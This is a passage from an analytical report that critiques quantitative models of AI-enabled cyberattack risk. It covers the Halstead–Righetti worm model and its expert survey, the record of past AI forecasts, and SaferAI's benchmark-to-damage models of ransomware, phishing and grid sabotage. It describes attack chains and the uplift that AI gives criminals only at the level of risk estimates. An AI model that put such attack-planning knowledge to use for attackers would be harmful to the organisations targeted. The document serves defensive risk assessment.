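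The groups differ even more about what AI would change. Suppose again that class 2's chance of developing an exploit rises to 25% and nothing else changes. Using the authors' medians, class 2's share of the risk rises from almost zero to 29%. Using the superforecasters' medians, it reaches only 6%, because other attackers already pose so much risk. Using the experts' medians, it stays at zero, because their median for class 2's chance of completing the other tasks is 0%, which cancels any gain in exploit skill.

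If AI also made the other tasks certain to succeed, class 2 would account for 83% of the risk using the authors' medians, 47% using the superforecasters' and 34% using the experts'. The experts' zero is probably a small number rounded down, so it is weak evidence that AI would add nothing.

### Multiplying one attacker's skill by a whole class's willingness

The most serious problem with the formula is that it multiplies the chance that one randomly chosen member of a class can build a worm (capability) by the chance that at least one member, out of perhaps tens of thousands, would release it (willingness). This is correct only under Halstead and Righetti's simplifying assumption that all members of a class are equally able, so that either everyone can build a worm or nobody can.

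Real hackers differ from one another, which changes the estimate. For example, if class 2 has a capability of 25% and a willingness of 85%, and its members are either all able or all unable, the chance of an attack is 0.25 × 0.85, or about 21%.

Now suppose instead that a quarter of the hackers are able and that ability has nothing to do with willingness. In a large class where each person is very unlikely to attack, an 85% chance of at least one willing attacker implies an average of −ln(0.15) ≈ 1.9 willing attackers a year. A quarter of them would be able, which leaves an average of 0.47. The chance of at least one is then 1 − e^(−0.47), or about 38%. In general, the chance is

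1 − (1 − willingness)^capability

The second calculation fits Elite Exploit Uplift better because that term refers to a share of attackers. Applying this calculation to class 2 in the earlier illustration raises the marginal damage from $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion if AI helps only with exploits, and from $8 billion to $14 billion if it also removes the other obstacles.

The error can be far larger for hobbyists. Halstead and Righetti put class 1's willingness, the chance that at least one hobbyist is willing to attack in a given year, at 98% to 100%. That narrow range covers very different numbers of willing attackers. A 98% chance implies about four a year, but if one in 10,000 of the world's million hobbyists were willing, there would be 100, and the chance would round to 100%. If AI enabled 1% of hobbyists to build a worm, the chance of an attack would be about 4% with four willing attackers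 and 63% with 100. The published formula gives about 1% in both cases.

Ability and willingness may not be independent. Skilled hackers can earn good money legally, which would make them less willing than average and lower these figures. But anyone who spends three months working full-time on an exploit is unusually determined, which could raise the figures.

A similar problem affects the two parts of capability. The 8% chance of managing the other tasks is for a typical class 2 hacker who already has an exploit, but a hacker skilled enough to develop one, even with AI, is probably better than average at the rest of the work. In the extreme case, all of the 8% who can do the other tasks would be among the 25% who can develop exploits. Then 8% of the class could build a worm, rather than 2%, and the marginal damage in the first uplift scenario would be $2.5 billion instead of $0.6 billion,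 with the rest of the formula unchanged.

Halstead and Righetti acknowledge part of the problem in a footnote. They write that willingness depends on how many attackers a class contains, and that it might have been better to include the number of attackers as a separate factor.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) combines several factors to estimate the risk that a lone attacker would start an epidemic. It starts with the number of people at each level of training, such as 200 million with a science or engineering degree, then estimates the share who could make a virus, the share whom the authorities would stop, and the share who would try in a given year. In the main scenario, AI raises the number of people who could engineer a virus from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%.

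The same structure would show how the worm model depends on class size. An 85% willingness in a class of 50,000 means that about one hacker in 26,000 would attack in a given year. At that rate, if 2% of class 2 could build a worm, the chance of an attack would be 0.8% if the class had 10,000 members and 7% if it had 100,000.

Someone has to estimate each factor added to a model. Halstead and Righetti argue that simple models usually forecast as well as complex ones when data are scarce, and that every extra factor gives researchers another choice that readers will struggle to check. That is a good argument against a model with thirty factors but a weaker argument against this one, since they had already asked their respondents how many attackers each class contains. The result would still be imprecise after the change. Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI help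 runs from 0.15% to 13%.

### Checking the baseline against history

The baseline damage, unlike the marginal damage, can be compared with past attacks. Halstead and Righetti count two data-damaging worms since 2009 that each cost at least $1 billion, WannaCry and NotPetya. Two attacks in about 16 years is a rate of roughly 13% a year. Together they cost about $11 billion, or $0.7 billion a year, which Halstead and Righetti describe as on the order of $1 billion.

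The illustration from the authors' medians gave a reasonably close total of $1.6 billion a year, but with a third as many attacks and an average cost per attack seven times as high.

The gap in frequency is smaller than it looks because the model estimates the chance of at least one attack in a year, and both worms appeared in 2017. One year in 16 is about 6%, not far from 4.2%. The two attacks also depended on the same leak, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Even if they were independent, the 90% interval for two events in 16 years would run from about 2% to 39% a year.

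The gap in cost is also unsurprising, because under the lognormal distribution described above there is a one in five chance that two attacks would both cost $10 billion or less. The record is too short to establish whether a $100 billion worm is a real possibility, and most of the model's expected damage comes from attacks larger than any that have happened.

The survey respondents' medians fit the historical record less well. If the chance of an attack were 38% a year, as the experts estimated, the probability of seeing attacks in at most one of 16 years would be about 0.5%. At the superforecasters' 26%, it would be about 6%. Attackers may have become more dangerous since 2009, which would make the past a poor guide, but the change would have to be large to justify the experts' figure.

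The respondents may have been thinking of smaller attacks, since the survey set no minimum cost, while the historical count includes only worms that cost at least $1 billion. A 38% chance each year of a data-damaging worm of any size is much easier to believe. But many of those worms would cost less than $1 billion, so multiplying the 38% by an average cost of $39 billion would greatly exaggerate the expected damage.

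## What expert surveys add and where they disagree

Halstead and Righetti asked their survey respondents to estimate the overall risk directly, as well as the model's separate inputs. The direct estimates support the view that Elite Exploit Uplift would raise the risk several times over, but they include yearly totals that Halstead and Righetti find implausible.

### How the survey worked

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700 each. The superforecasters' earlier tournaments were about geopolitics. The experts knew about cybersecurity and AI's effects on it, and Halstead and Righetti chose them because they were available and easy to reach.

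| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | July–August 2025 | December 2025–January 2026 |
| Superforecasters | 13 | 13 |
| Experts | 8 (two answered a shorter version) | 4 |
| Main questions | Skill and willingness over three months; overall risk in 2026 | Skill and willingness over 12 months |

The second wave lengthened the period to 12 months because the model estimates yearly risk. Respondents in that wave could also consider a report Anthropic had published on attackers misusing its models. As a result, the model's inputs come from the winter, while the direct estimates come from the previous summer. At most four of the eight experts who answered in the summer also answered in the winter.

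Before answering, respondents read a 16-page summary of the research. It left out Halstead and Righetti's own probabilities, which might have pulled the answers towards them. Halstead and Righetti now think they should have shared the full report, because respondents would have had more evidence and it would have been easier to tell why some of them disagreed with the authors. Unlike in a Delphi study, respondents could not discuss their answers and revise them.

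Halstead and Righetti mostly report medians, because many studies have found that a group's median estimate is more accurate than a typical member's. They argue that individual errors cancel out, which works for errors that differ from person to person. But all the respondents had read the same 16 pages, and a mistake or slant in them could have pushed every answer in the same direction.

### What each kind of question can reveal

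Asking experts to estimate the inputs to a threat model shows where they disagree. If two respondents differ only on whether criminal gangs would release a worm, researchers know what to study next. Experts may also find it easier to judge one step than the whole chain.

A direct question lets experts account for things the formula omits, such as a second attack in the same year. It also takes less explaining, so researchers can ask more people. If the direct answers differ consistently from the model's results, the respondents may disagree with one of the model's assumptions.

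The experts' median inputs imply a 38% chance of a data-damaging worm each year, and the superforecasters' imply 26%. When asked directly about the chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion in 2026, assuming no further progress in AI, the experts gave a median of about 12% and the superforecasters about 5%. The experts' two estimates are consistent if about a third of worms cost that much, and the superforecasters' are consistent if about a fifth do.

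The share is larger in the model, where about 55% of worms cost $10 billion or more if the cost range of $1 billion to $150 billion is a 90% interval on a lognormal curve. The respondents therefore seem to expect many worms to spread poorly or do little harm, and the model's cost range mostly excludes such worms. The comparison is rough because the answers come from different months and partly different experts, but it is another reason to think the range starts too high.

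### The chance of a $10 billion worm

Since 2009, one worm, NotPetya, has cost about $10 billion. One such event in 16 years suggests a yearly chance of about 6%, but it is also consistent with any chance from about 0.3% to 26%. We therefore cannot tell from the historical record whether the experts' estimate of 12% or the superforecasters' 5% is more accurate.

To estimate yearly losses from these probabilities, Halstead and Righetti assume that such an attack would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Their median estimate is $2.4 billion using the experts' answers and $990 million using the superforecasters', and they consider both roughly in line with history. The average losses would be higher. If costs follow a lognormal distribution, the mean cost in that range is about $40 billion, and multiplying it by the median probabilities gives about $5 billion for the experts and $2 billion for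 the superforecasters.

Halstead and Righetti then asked respondents to suppose that a study had found Elite Exploit Uplift. The experts' median rose 3.5-fold, to 41%, and the superforecasters' tripled, to 15%. In their written reasons, respondents said that class 2 hackers are numerous and less restrained than the strongest states. They also thought less skilled attackers were more likely to cause enormous damage by accident, because they aim poorly. Several expected a dangerous period in which attackers had the new capability and defenders had not caught up.

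The experts' 41% is hard to reconcile with their inputs, which imply that exploits don't make class 2 hackers more dangerous. The explanation may be that several respondents, according to their written reasons, took the study's result as a sign that gangs and states would become more capable too.

Halstead and Righetti interpret the increases as evidence that respondents see exploits as the key bottleneck. That is reasonable, but respondents may also have assumed that an AI model able to write such exploits would help with the other tasks. They were asked what they would believe after learning the study's result, not what exploits alone would change.

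### How a remote outcome dominates the total

The largest figures come from a question about the combined damage from all data-damaging worms in 2026. Respondents assigned probabilities to ranges of damage, each ten times as high as the one before. The researchers multiplied each probability by a damage figure for its range and showed each respondent the sum, which they could change if it did not match what they believed.

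The ranges differ so much in size that a very unlikely one can contribute more than a likely one. The next table shows this for two ranges, using the median baseline probabilities. For each contribution, the lower figure uses the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale, and the higher figure uses the ordinary midpoint. For the range from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, these midpoints are $3.2 trillion and $5.5 trillion.

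| Total damage in 2026 | Experts: probability | Adds to expected damage | Superforecasters: probability | Adds to expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million–$1 billion | 20% | $63–110 million | 35% | $110–190 million |
| $1 trillion–$10 trillion | 0.095% | $3.0–5.2 billion | 0.1% | $3.2–5.5 billion |

In the experts' estimates, an outcome expected about once in a thousand years adds nearly 50 times as much to the total cost as one expected every five years. Few people can tell from experience whether the annual probability of such a rare event is 0.1% or 0.01%. Yet using 0.01% would cut that outcome's contribution to about $0.3–0.5 billion and lower the total by several billion dollars.

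The table below shows the median totals that respondents confirmed and their answers about a single $10 billion worm. The last row divides the total by the chance of such a worm, which gives roughly how much the large attacks would have to cost on average to account for the whole total.

| | Experts: baseline | Experts: with uplift | Superforecasters: baseline | Superforecasters: with uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
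| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion | 12% | 41% | 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all worms in 2026 | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |
| Implied average cost of a large attack | $130 billion | $160 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |

The last row is approximate because the medians may come from different respondents, smaller worms account for some of the damage, and a year could bring more than one large attack. Even so, three of the four averages are above $150 billion, which Halstead and Righetti treat as close to the most damage one worm could do today. Since an average cannot exceed the maximum, either that limit is too low or the respondents' totals are too high.

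### Why the authors doubt these totals

Halstead and Righetti call the baseline totals implausible because they are about ten times the historical rate of roughly $1 billion a year. They don't think smaller worms, which the historical figure leaves out, could account for the difference, because worms spread exponentially, so a few very large attacks should cause most of the damage. They give more weight to their other estimates.

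The historical comparison is a weaker reason to doubt the totals than it looks, because if rare, enormous attacks cause most of the damage, a short record will usually miss them and make the average look too low. A 16-year record has about a 98% chance of missing a once-in-a-thousand-years event. The evidence on costs is a better reason for doubt. A worm that did $1 trillion of damage would be a hundred times as costly as NotPetya, and slowing growth, disconnected machines and reusable clean-up methods all make that level of damage hard to reach.

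The trillion-dollar range also explains only part of the gap. Subtracting its contribution would leave about $10 billion to $12 billion for the experts and $5 billion to $7 billion for the superforecasters, still several times the historical rate. These figures are rough because medians for separate ranges do not add up to the median total.

The Forecasting Research Institute conducted a later survey in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asking experts and superforecasters to estimate the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031, or roughly 3% a year. If every such event were a worm costing $300 billion, the expected damage would be about $10 billion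 a year. The figure for worms alone would be lower, since the forecast also covers infrastructure failures, military systems and other causes. The panel was not told to assume Elite Exploit Uplift, but it answered after Mythos Preview had appeared, and its forecast fits poorly with an estimate of $67 billion a year from worms.

These doubts matter because the totals appear in the abstract of the GovAI report, which states that median expected damages rose "two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars". The abstract warns that all the estimates are highly uncertain, but it does not mention that the report rejects the baseline from which the damages rose. The "tens of billions" figure is an average that depends heavily on a few disastrous outcomes, but a reader could easily take it as the cost of a typical year with the new capability.

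The relative increase may be more reliable than the totals. If respondents overestimated both scenarios by the same factor, the error cancels when one is divided by the other. The experts' total rose 4.5-fold and the superforecasters' 3.3-fold. On a historical baseline of $1 billion a year, these increases would add $3.5 billion and $2.3 billion, within the simulation's central estimates of $1 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows whether the errors were equal, though, and the survey can't support an estimate more precise than "billions of dollars a year".

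### Are such numbers worth having?

With so few respondents, the median can be a figure that none of them believes. Four experts estimated class 4's exploit skill, and their median of 27% is halfway between the middle two answers, which falls in the gap between two camps. A fifth expert's answer could have moved the median to either side.

The experts may also be unrepresentative. Some had commented on drafts of the report, so their agreement that exploits are the bottleneck is not fully independent of the authors' argument. Halstead and Righetti say this does not apply to the superforecasters, though those forecasters also learned about the threat from the authors' summary.

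Nobody can ever score the answers about damage, because the baseline assumes that AI stopped improving, which did not happen, and the other scenario assumes a study that nobody ran. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with clear answers and regular feedback, so they may be less accurate about a hypothetical study and an attack larger than any on record.

People may also answer all such questions in much the same way. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a similar survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities. This fivefold increase is close to the three- to fivefold increases for worms. AI may really affect the two risks similarly, or people who hear that something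 alarming has happened may raise their first estimate severalfold, whatever the subject.

Halstead and Righetti accept most of these criticisms but still prefer written numbers to unstated intuition, which has the same faults, only harder to see. They do not want numbers to replace qualitative judgement, and they label their own estimates of skill and willingness as high, moderate or low confidence, much as the UN's climate panel does. They have high confidence that some hobbyist would release a worm, but low confidence in their estimates of whether gangs and states would.

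The trillion-dollar range shows why it helps to write probabilities down. An official who felt that worms were "potentially catastrophic" might be relying on the same one-in-a-thousand outcome, and nobody could tell. When the probability is written down, a reader who thinks it is ten times too high can recalculate the estimate. Someone who reads only the abstract can't do this, because it gives the number without the calculation.

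### How well forecasters have predicted AI

Forecasters have usually expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. However, its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

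More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

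AI's hacking skill seems to have been especially easy to underestimate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were nearly exact on a test of very hard mathematics (40% forecast, 40.7% achieved) but too low on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges (62% forecast, 82% best result). Respondents to the biology survey also underestimated AI. They did not expect the capabilities they were asked about to arrive before 2030, but *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that AI already had some of them.

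At least one set of forecasts erred in the opposite direction, overestimating how much AI would help people. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the results with forecasts from 77 people. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet-only group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

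Superforecasters came closest, with a median forecast of 16% for the novices with AI, while virologists expected 40%. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain. When Parry and colleagues told respondents the results and showed them one another's forecasts, their estimates of epidemic risk moved closer together. A discussion round might also have brought estimates in the worm survey closer together, though people can converge on a wrong answer.

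The two groups' forecasting records give no clear reason to prefer the experts' 41% to the superforecasters' 15%. Experts have predicted AI progress more accurately, but superforecasters were better at predicting the laboratory trial, and the two groups were equally accurate overall in the 2022 tournament.

Forecasters' track record also cannot be used to correct the damage estimates in either direction. Forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, but the damage estimates took the capability as given, so that error does not affect them. Forecasters were also overconfident about whether novices could complete hard tasks with AI. Elite Exploit Uplift partly assumes such success, since a quarter of its class 2 hackers already have their exploits. Its damage estimates depend on what those hackers would do next and what that would cost, and no one has yet scored a forecast of either.

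## Models that turn benchmark scores into damage estimates

Halstead and Righetti asked survey respondents what would follow from one hypothetical test result. An estimate for a model that scores just below or far above that result would require another survey. SaferAI has tried to avoid this by making risk a function of a model's test score. Experts estimate in advance how much each level of performance would help an attacker, and anyone who tests a new model can then look up the corresponding damage estimate.

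### The pilot study

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, first tried the idea on one part of one attack. In their scenario, a criminal group sends carefully targeted emails to staff at a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. It then installs malware and steals data or money, or demands a ransom. The scenario has six parts:

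1. the number of groups that would attempt such an attack
2. the number of attempts each group makes in a year
3. the chance that the emails get the group into the company's systems
4. the chance that the group creates and installs working malware
5. the chance that it then achieves its aims, such as finding and copying valuable data
6. the damage from a successful attack

The experts estimated only the fourth part, because it depends on coding skill, which several benchmarks measure. The pilot used Cybench, a set of 40 "capture the flag" challenges. In each, the player must break into a small program or crack a code to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench also records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one, which gives a rough measure of difficulty.

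Murray and colleagues picked five challenges that had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each, they asked experts how likely the group would be to produce working malware if this were the hardest challenge its AI model could solve. Professional forecasters had earlier put the chance without AI at 25%. The experts thought the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised it to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest challenges would raise it to 40–65%.

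The second range is wide because the experts worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. On the fourth challenge, three experts in one group gave final answers of 55% to 60%, while two in the other gave 33%. The first group reasoned that many gangs have weak technical skills, so an AI model that could solve hard problems would help them a lot. The second group replied that a challenge isolates one problem, whereas real malware has to deal with many connected ones. They also argued that few criminals know how to use AI well.

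Both groups were told to assume the same AI skill, so they disagreed only about what a score means outside the test. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more such challenges would not resolve this disagreement.

Solving a harder challenge also didn't always indicate that an AI would be more useful. One expert lowered an estimate from 45% to 40% when moving from a challenge that had taken humans 42 minutes to one that had taken 123 minutes. The longer challenge seemed more tedious than creative to the expert, so solving it was weaker evidence that the AI could help with malware.

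The percentages deserve little weight. The experts had 15 minutes for each challenge, and some said that working from the easiest challenge to the hardest had prompted them to raise their answer each time. The researchers also discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question.

### Nine kinds of attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to whole attacks in December 2025. Each of their models multiplies four factors:

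expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per successful attack

They built nine such models, using the same five classes of attacker as the worm model.

| Attacker class | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing, then changing the payment details on an invoice | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks |
| 2 | Getting in with bought passwords, stealing data and threatening to publish it | Small organisations with sensitive data, such as clinics and law firms |
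| 2 | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals | Small and medium-sized firms |
| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails, sometimes for ransom | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies |
| 3 | Ransomware, entering through a flaw in a public web application | Firms with 75–250 employees |
| 3 | The same | Firms with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion |
| 4 | Sabotage of the electricity supply | A regional power company |
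| 4 | The same | A power company covering several US states |
| 5 | Espionage with malware that keeps rewriting itself | A large aerospace and weapons contractor |

In their separate methods paper, Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. They narrowed these down partly by choosing attacks that were common in the past and partly by choosing ones where they expected AI to help. Because of the second criterion, AI could raise the risk in most of the nine models without raising the risk of most attacks.

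Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques grouped under 14 "tactics", or aims, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. A model includes a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack. For example, the ransomware models leave out persistence (keeping a way back into the network) because gangs now often finish before they need one.

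The chance that the whole attempt succeeds is then

P(success) = ∏ᵢ P(*s*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ₋₁, *B*)

Here *s*ᵢ stands for success at step *i*, *B* is the benchmark score of the attacker's AI model, and the vertical bar means "given that". Each estimate therefore assumes that the previous step worked and that the model has a certain score.

### Placing a model on the scale

The nine models use Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench, which consists of real flaws that outsiders reported to software projects for a reward. In each task, an AI agent has to detect, exploit or patch a flaw. Murray and colleagues use the detection tasks, which are the hardest of the three types.

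Each factor is matched to whichever benchmark seems closer to it. In the small-firm ransomware model, BountyBench informs the estimates for getting into the network, running malicious code and gaining higher privileges, and for the number of gangs and attempts. Cybench informs the other estimates, including the size of the ransom.

Murray and colleagues had a language model rank 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest, because the benchmark does not rank them itself, and asked a human expert to check part of the list. The best available AI agent had solved five of these tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. To place the agent on this scale, they added up the five ranks, which gave 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder.

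That description fits this agent poorly, because it had solved only two of the 14 easiest tasks but also three much harder ones. The experts' estimates therefore apply to a hypothetical AI that masters easier tasks before harder ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call the procedure imperfect. The mismatch could make the estimate too high or too low, depending on whether attackers benefit more from reliable help with simple flaws or occasional help with difficult ones.

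### Human and simulated experts

A Delphi study is a survey in which experts answer, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to theirs, and nine took part. Superforecasters led an online discussion between the two rounds. For every estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

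The small-firm ransomware model has ten factors to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to provide 50 sets of numbers with reasons. This took too long to repeat for the other eight models. For those, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

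The human experts discussed obstacles that no hacking test measures. Some doubted that AI would create many new ransomware gangs, because technical skill is not the main barrier to entry. LockBit, once the largest ransomware operation, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if they recognise the gang's name. Others thought that new gangs could manage without ties to an established one by using old, freely available ransomware code.

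Human and simulated experts both estimated values for the small-firm model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the estimates are multiplied together. As a result, the human experts' estimate of how much AI raises the total risk was much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large.

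The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. Murray and colleagues suggest that the five characters may have been too similar. This is likely, since one language model played all five. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI. Nobody knows whether they or the humans are closer to the truth, but eight of the nine models rely on the simulated experts, which gave lower figures than the humans in the only direct comparison.

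### From a score to dollars

The small-firm ransomware model shows how the method produces a damage estimate. Murray and colleagues start with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware rented from its developers. They assume that 200 of these are groups of about ten people and that 40% of the groups attack small firms. Of those, 40% both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of that subset get in through software flaws, which leaves about ten groups.

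Each group makes about 200 attempts a year. Recovering from a successful attack costs the victim $650,000. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000 and so adds an average of $165,000 per successful attack. The average total loss per successful attack is therefore $815,000.

The table shows the most likely value of each factor without AI and at two levels of AI ability. The AI figures come from the simulated experts. Each of the four easier steps, such as finding and copying data, already succeeds at least 85% of the time. The method does not re-estimate such steps, so the table keeps them constant.

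| | Without AI | Best AI in October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving between machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Four easier steps combined | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| **Chance that an attempt succeeds** | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
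| **Number of groups** | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| **Attempts per group per year** | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| **Loss per successful attack** | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| **Expected yearly loss** | $104 million | $246 million | $555 million |

Multiplying the most likely values gives the bottom row. (Murray and colleagues round more and get $102 million for the first column.) Each change is modest, but together they raise the loss 2.4-fold with the AI of October 2025 and more than fivefold with the most capable AI the model covers.

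Taking logarithms turns the product of the factors into a sum, which gives each factor a share of the total increase. With the AI of October 2025, the chance of success rises 1.63-fold and the total rises 2.36-fold, so the chance of success accounts for ln(1.63) / ln(2.36), or about 57%, of the increase. The number of groups accounts for 21%, the loss per attack for 13% and the number of attempts for 8%. Murray and colleagues use this method for all nine models.

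The Monte Carlo simulation's most common result with the AI of October 2025 is $103 million a year. This can't be compared directly with the $102 million estimate without AI, which comes from multiplying best guesses, so the similar figures don't show that AI made no difference. Several steps in the simulation have a small chance of being much harder than the best guess, which lowers its most common result. Its 90% interval runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion.

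Murray and colleagues check the baseline against ransom payments. Their ten groups of ten people would collect about $20 million a year. They assume that roughly 3,000 people work as affiliates, who at the same rate would collect $600 million a year. This is close to one industry estimate of actual payments in 2024, $813 million.

However, ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled loss. The rest is the cost of recovery, which comes from a survey by the security company Sophos. At least one year's survey asked firms about their most significant attack, so the figure may be too high for a typical attack.

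The number of successful attacks is also uncertain. Court cases and leaked records suggest three to six a year for each affiliate, but an affiliate can be one person or a whole gang. A group of ten would succeed 30 to 60 times a year if each member counts as an affiliate, or three to six times if the whole group counts as one. The model's figure of 13 lies between these two ranges.

### Where AI helps most

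AI as of October 2025 raises the expected loss in seven of the nine models. The largest relative increase is for phishing by amateurs. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI already helps criminals research their victims and write personalized emails.

This result has the least support from the benchmarks, since neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people. It also conflicts with Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument that difficulty writing emails never held phishers back. The simulated experts seem to have relied on what was in Claude's training data about AI and phishing, so the estimate is closer to a general opinion than to one calculated from a test score.

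In two models, one of espionage by the strongest states and one of ransomware against large firms, AI lowers the expected loss. The simulated experts' explanation was that unreliable AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is possible, but elite hackers could stop using a tool that made them worse. Murray and colleagues identify a second cause in the method, which is that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

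No single factor accounts for most of the increase in every model, and the number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor. The simulated experts thought more attacks would attract more police attention and that gangs would lack the infrastructure for them. AI tends to help attackers most with breaking in, running malicious code, gaining privileges, moving between machines and carrying out the final damage. The pattern varies a great deal, and in some models AI lowers the chance of breaking in.

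The paired models test whether AI would let attackers move on to bigger targets. For ransomware, it seems not to, since AI increases the number of gangs attacking small firms but hardly changes the number attacking large ones. The results for power companies are mixed. More attackers go after the large company, but successful attacks increase more against the small one.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

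A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing how they affect one another. Each quantity's probabilities depend on the quantities with arrows pointing to it. When the value of one quantity becomes known, the rules of probability give new estimates for the rest. SaferAI's models are simple Bayesian networks, with arrows from the benchmark scores to the number of attackers, the steps and the losses.

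*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks more fully, by combining benchmarks with other evidence and updating the estimate as new evidence arrives. The other evidence could include red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from a model. The paper's case study is phishing.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new AI model would substantially help phishers. 30% of phishing campaigns would succeed with that help, and 10% without it. The expected success rate is then 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%.

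The model then passes a benchmark that 90% of helpful models would pass but only 30% of unhelpful ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is helpful becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

and the expected success rate rises to 19%. Next, red-teamers try to run a realistic campaign with the model. Suppose they would succeed with 60% of helpful models and 10% of unhelpful ones. If they succeed, the chance that the model is helpful rises to 82% and the expected success rate to 26%. If they fail, the figures fall to 25% and 15%.

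The calculation assumes that the two tests provide separate evidence. More tests improve the estimate only if they have different weaknesses. If both tests mainly measured how well the model writes, for example, the second result would add little, and treating it as new information would make the analysts overconfident.

Such a network could also include evidence from real incidents. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. An analyst would have to judge how likely such a case would be if AI helped criminals a lot and if it helped them only a little. That is difficult because the cases that become public are probably the most striking ones. SaferAI relies on benchmarks partly because it considers reports of AI-related incidents too scarce for statistical analysis.

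SaferAI's networks cannot yet combine evidence in this way, because each factor depends on only one benchmark. With five levels of ability per benchmark, experts would have to consider 25 combinations for every factor if it depended on two benchmarks, and 125 if it depended on three. The example avoids this by adding a hidden quantity, whether the model is helpful, and relating each test to it separately. Murray and colleagues suggest adding such hidden factors as a next step.

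Their simulation already handles correlated factors better than one that draws every input separately, because each run takes all its values from a single expert. An expert who expects AI to help with one step often expects it to help with others.

### When AI outgrows the benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. After that, further improvements in the models hardly change the score or the damage estimate based on it. For example, a model that had just mastered Cybench would get nearly the same estimate as one that could hack into any bank.

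SaferAI's middle column assumes an AI that solved about 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted, but the best result was already 82% by the end of 2025. Claude Mythos Preview has since produced working exploits for Firefox flaws in most of its attempts. The right-hand column is therefore probably a better guide to the AI of 2026, and SaferAI's model has no column for more capable AI.

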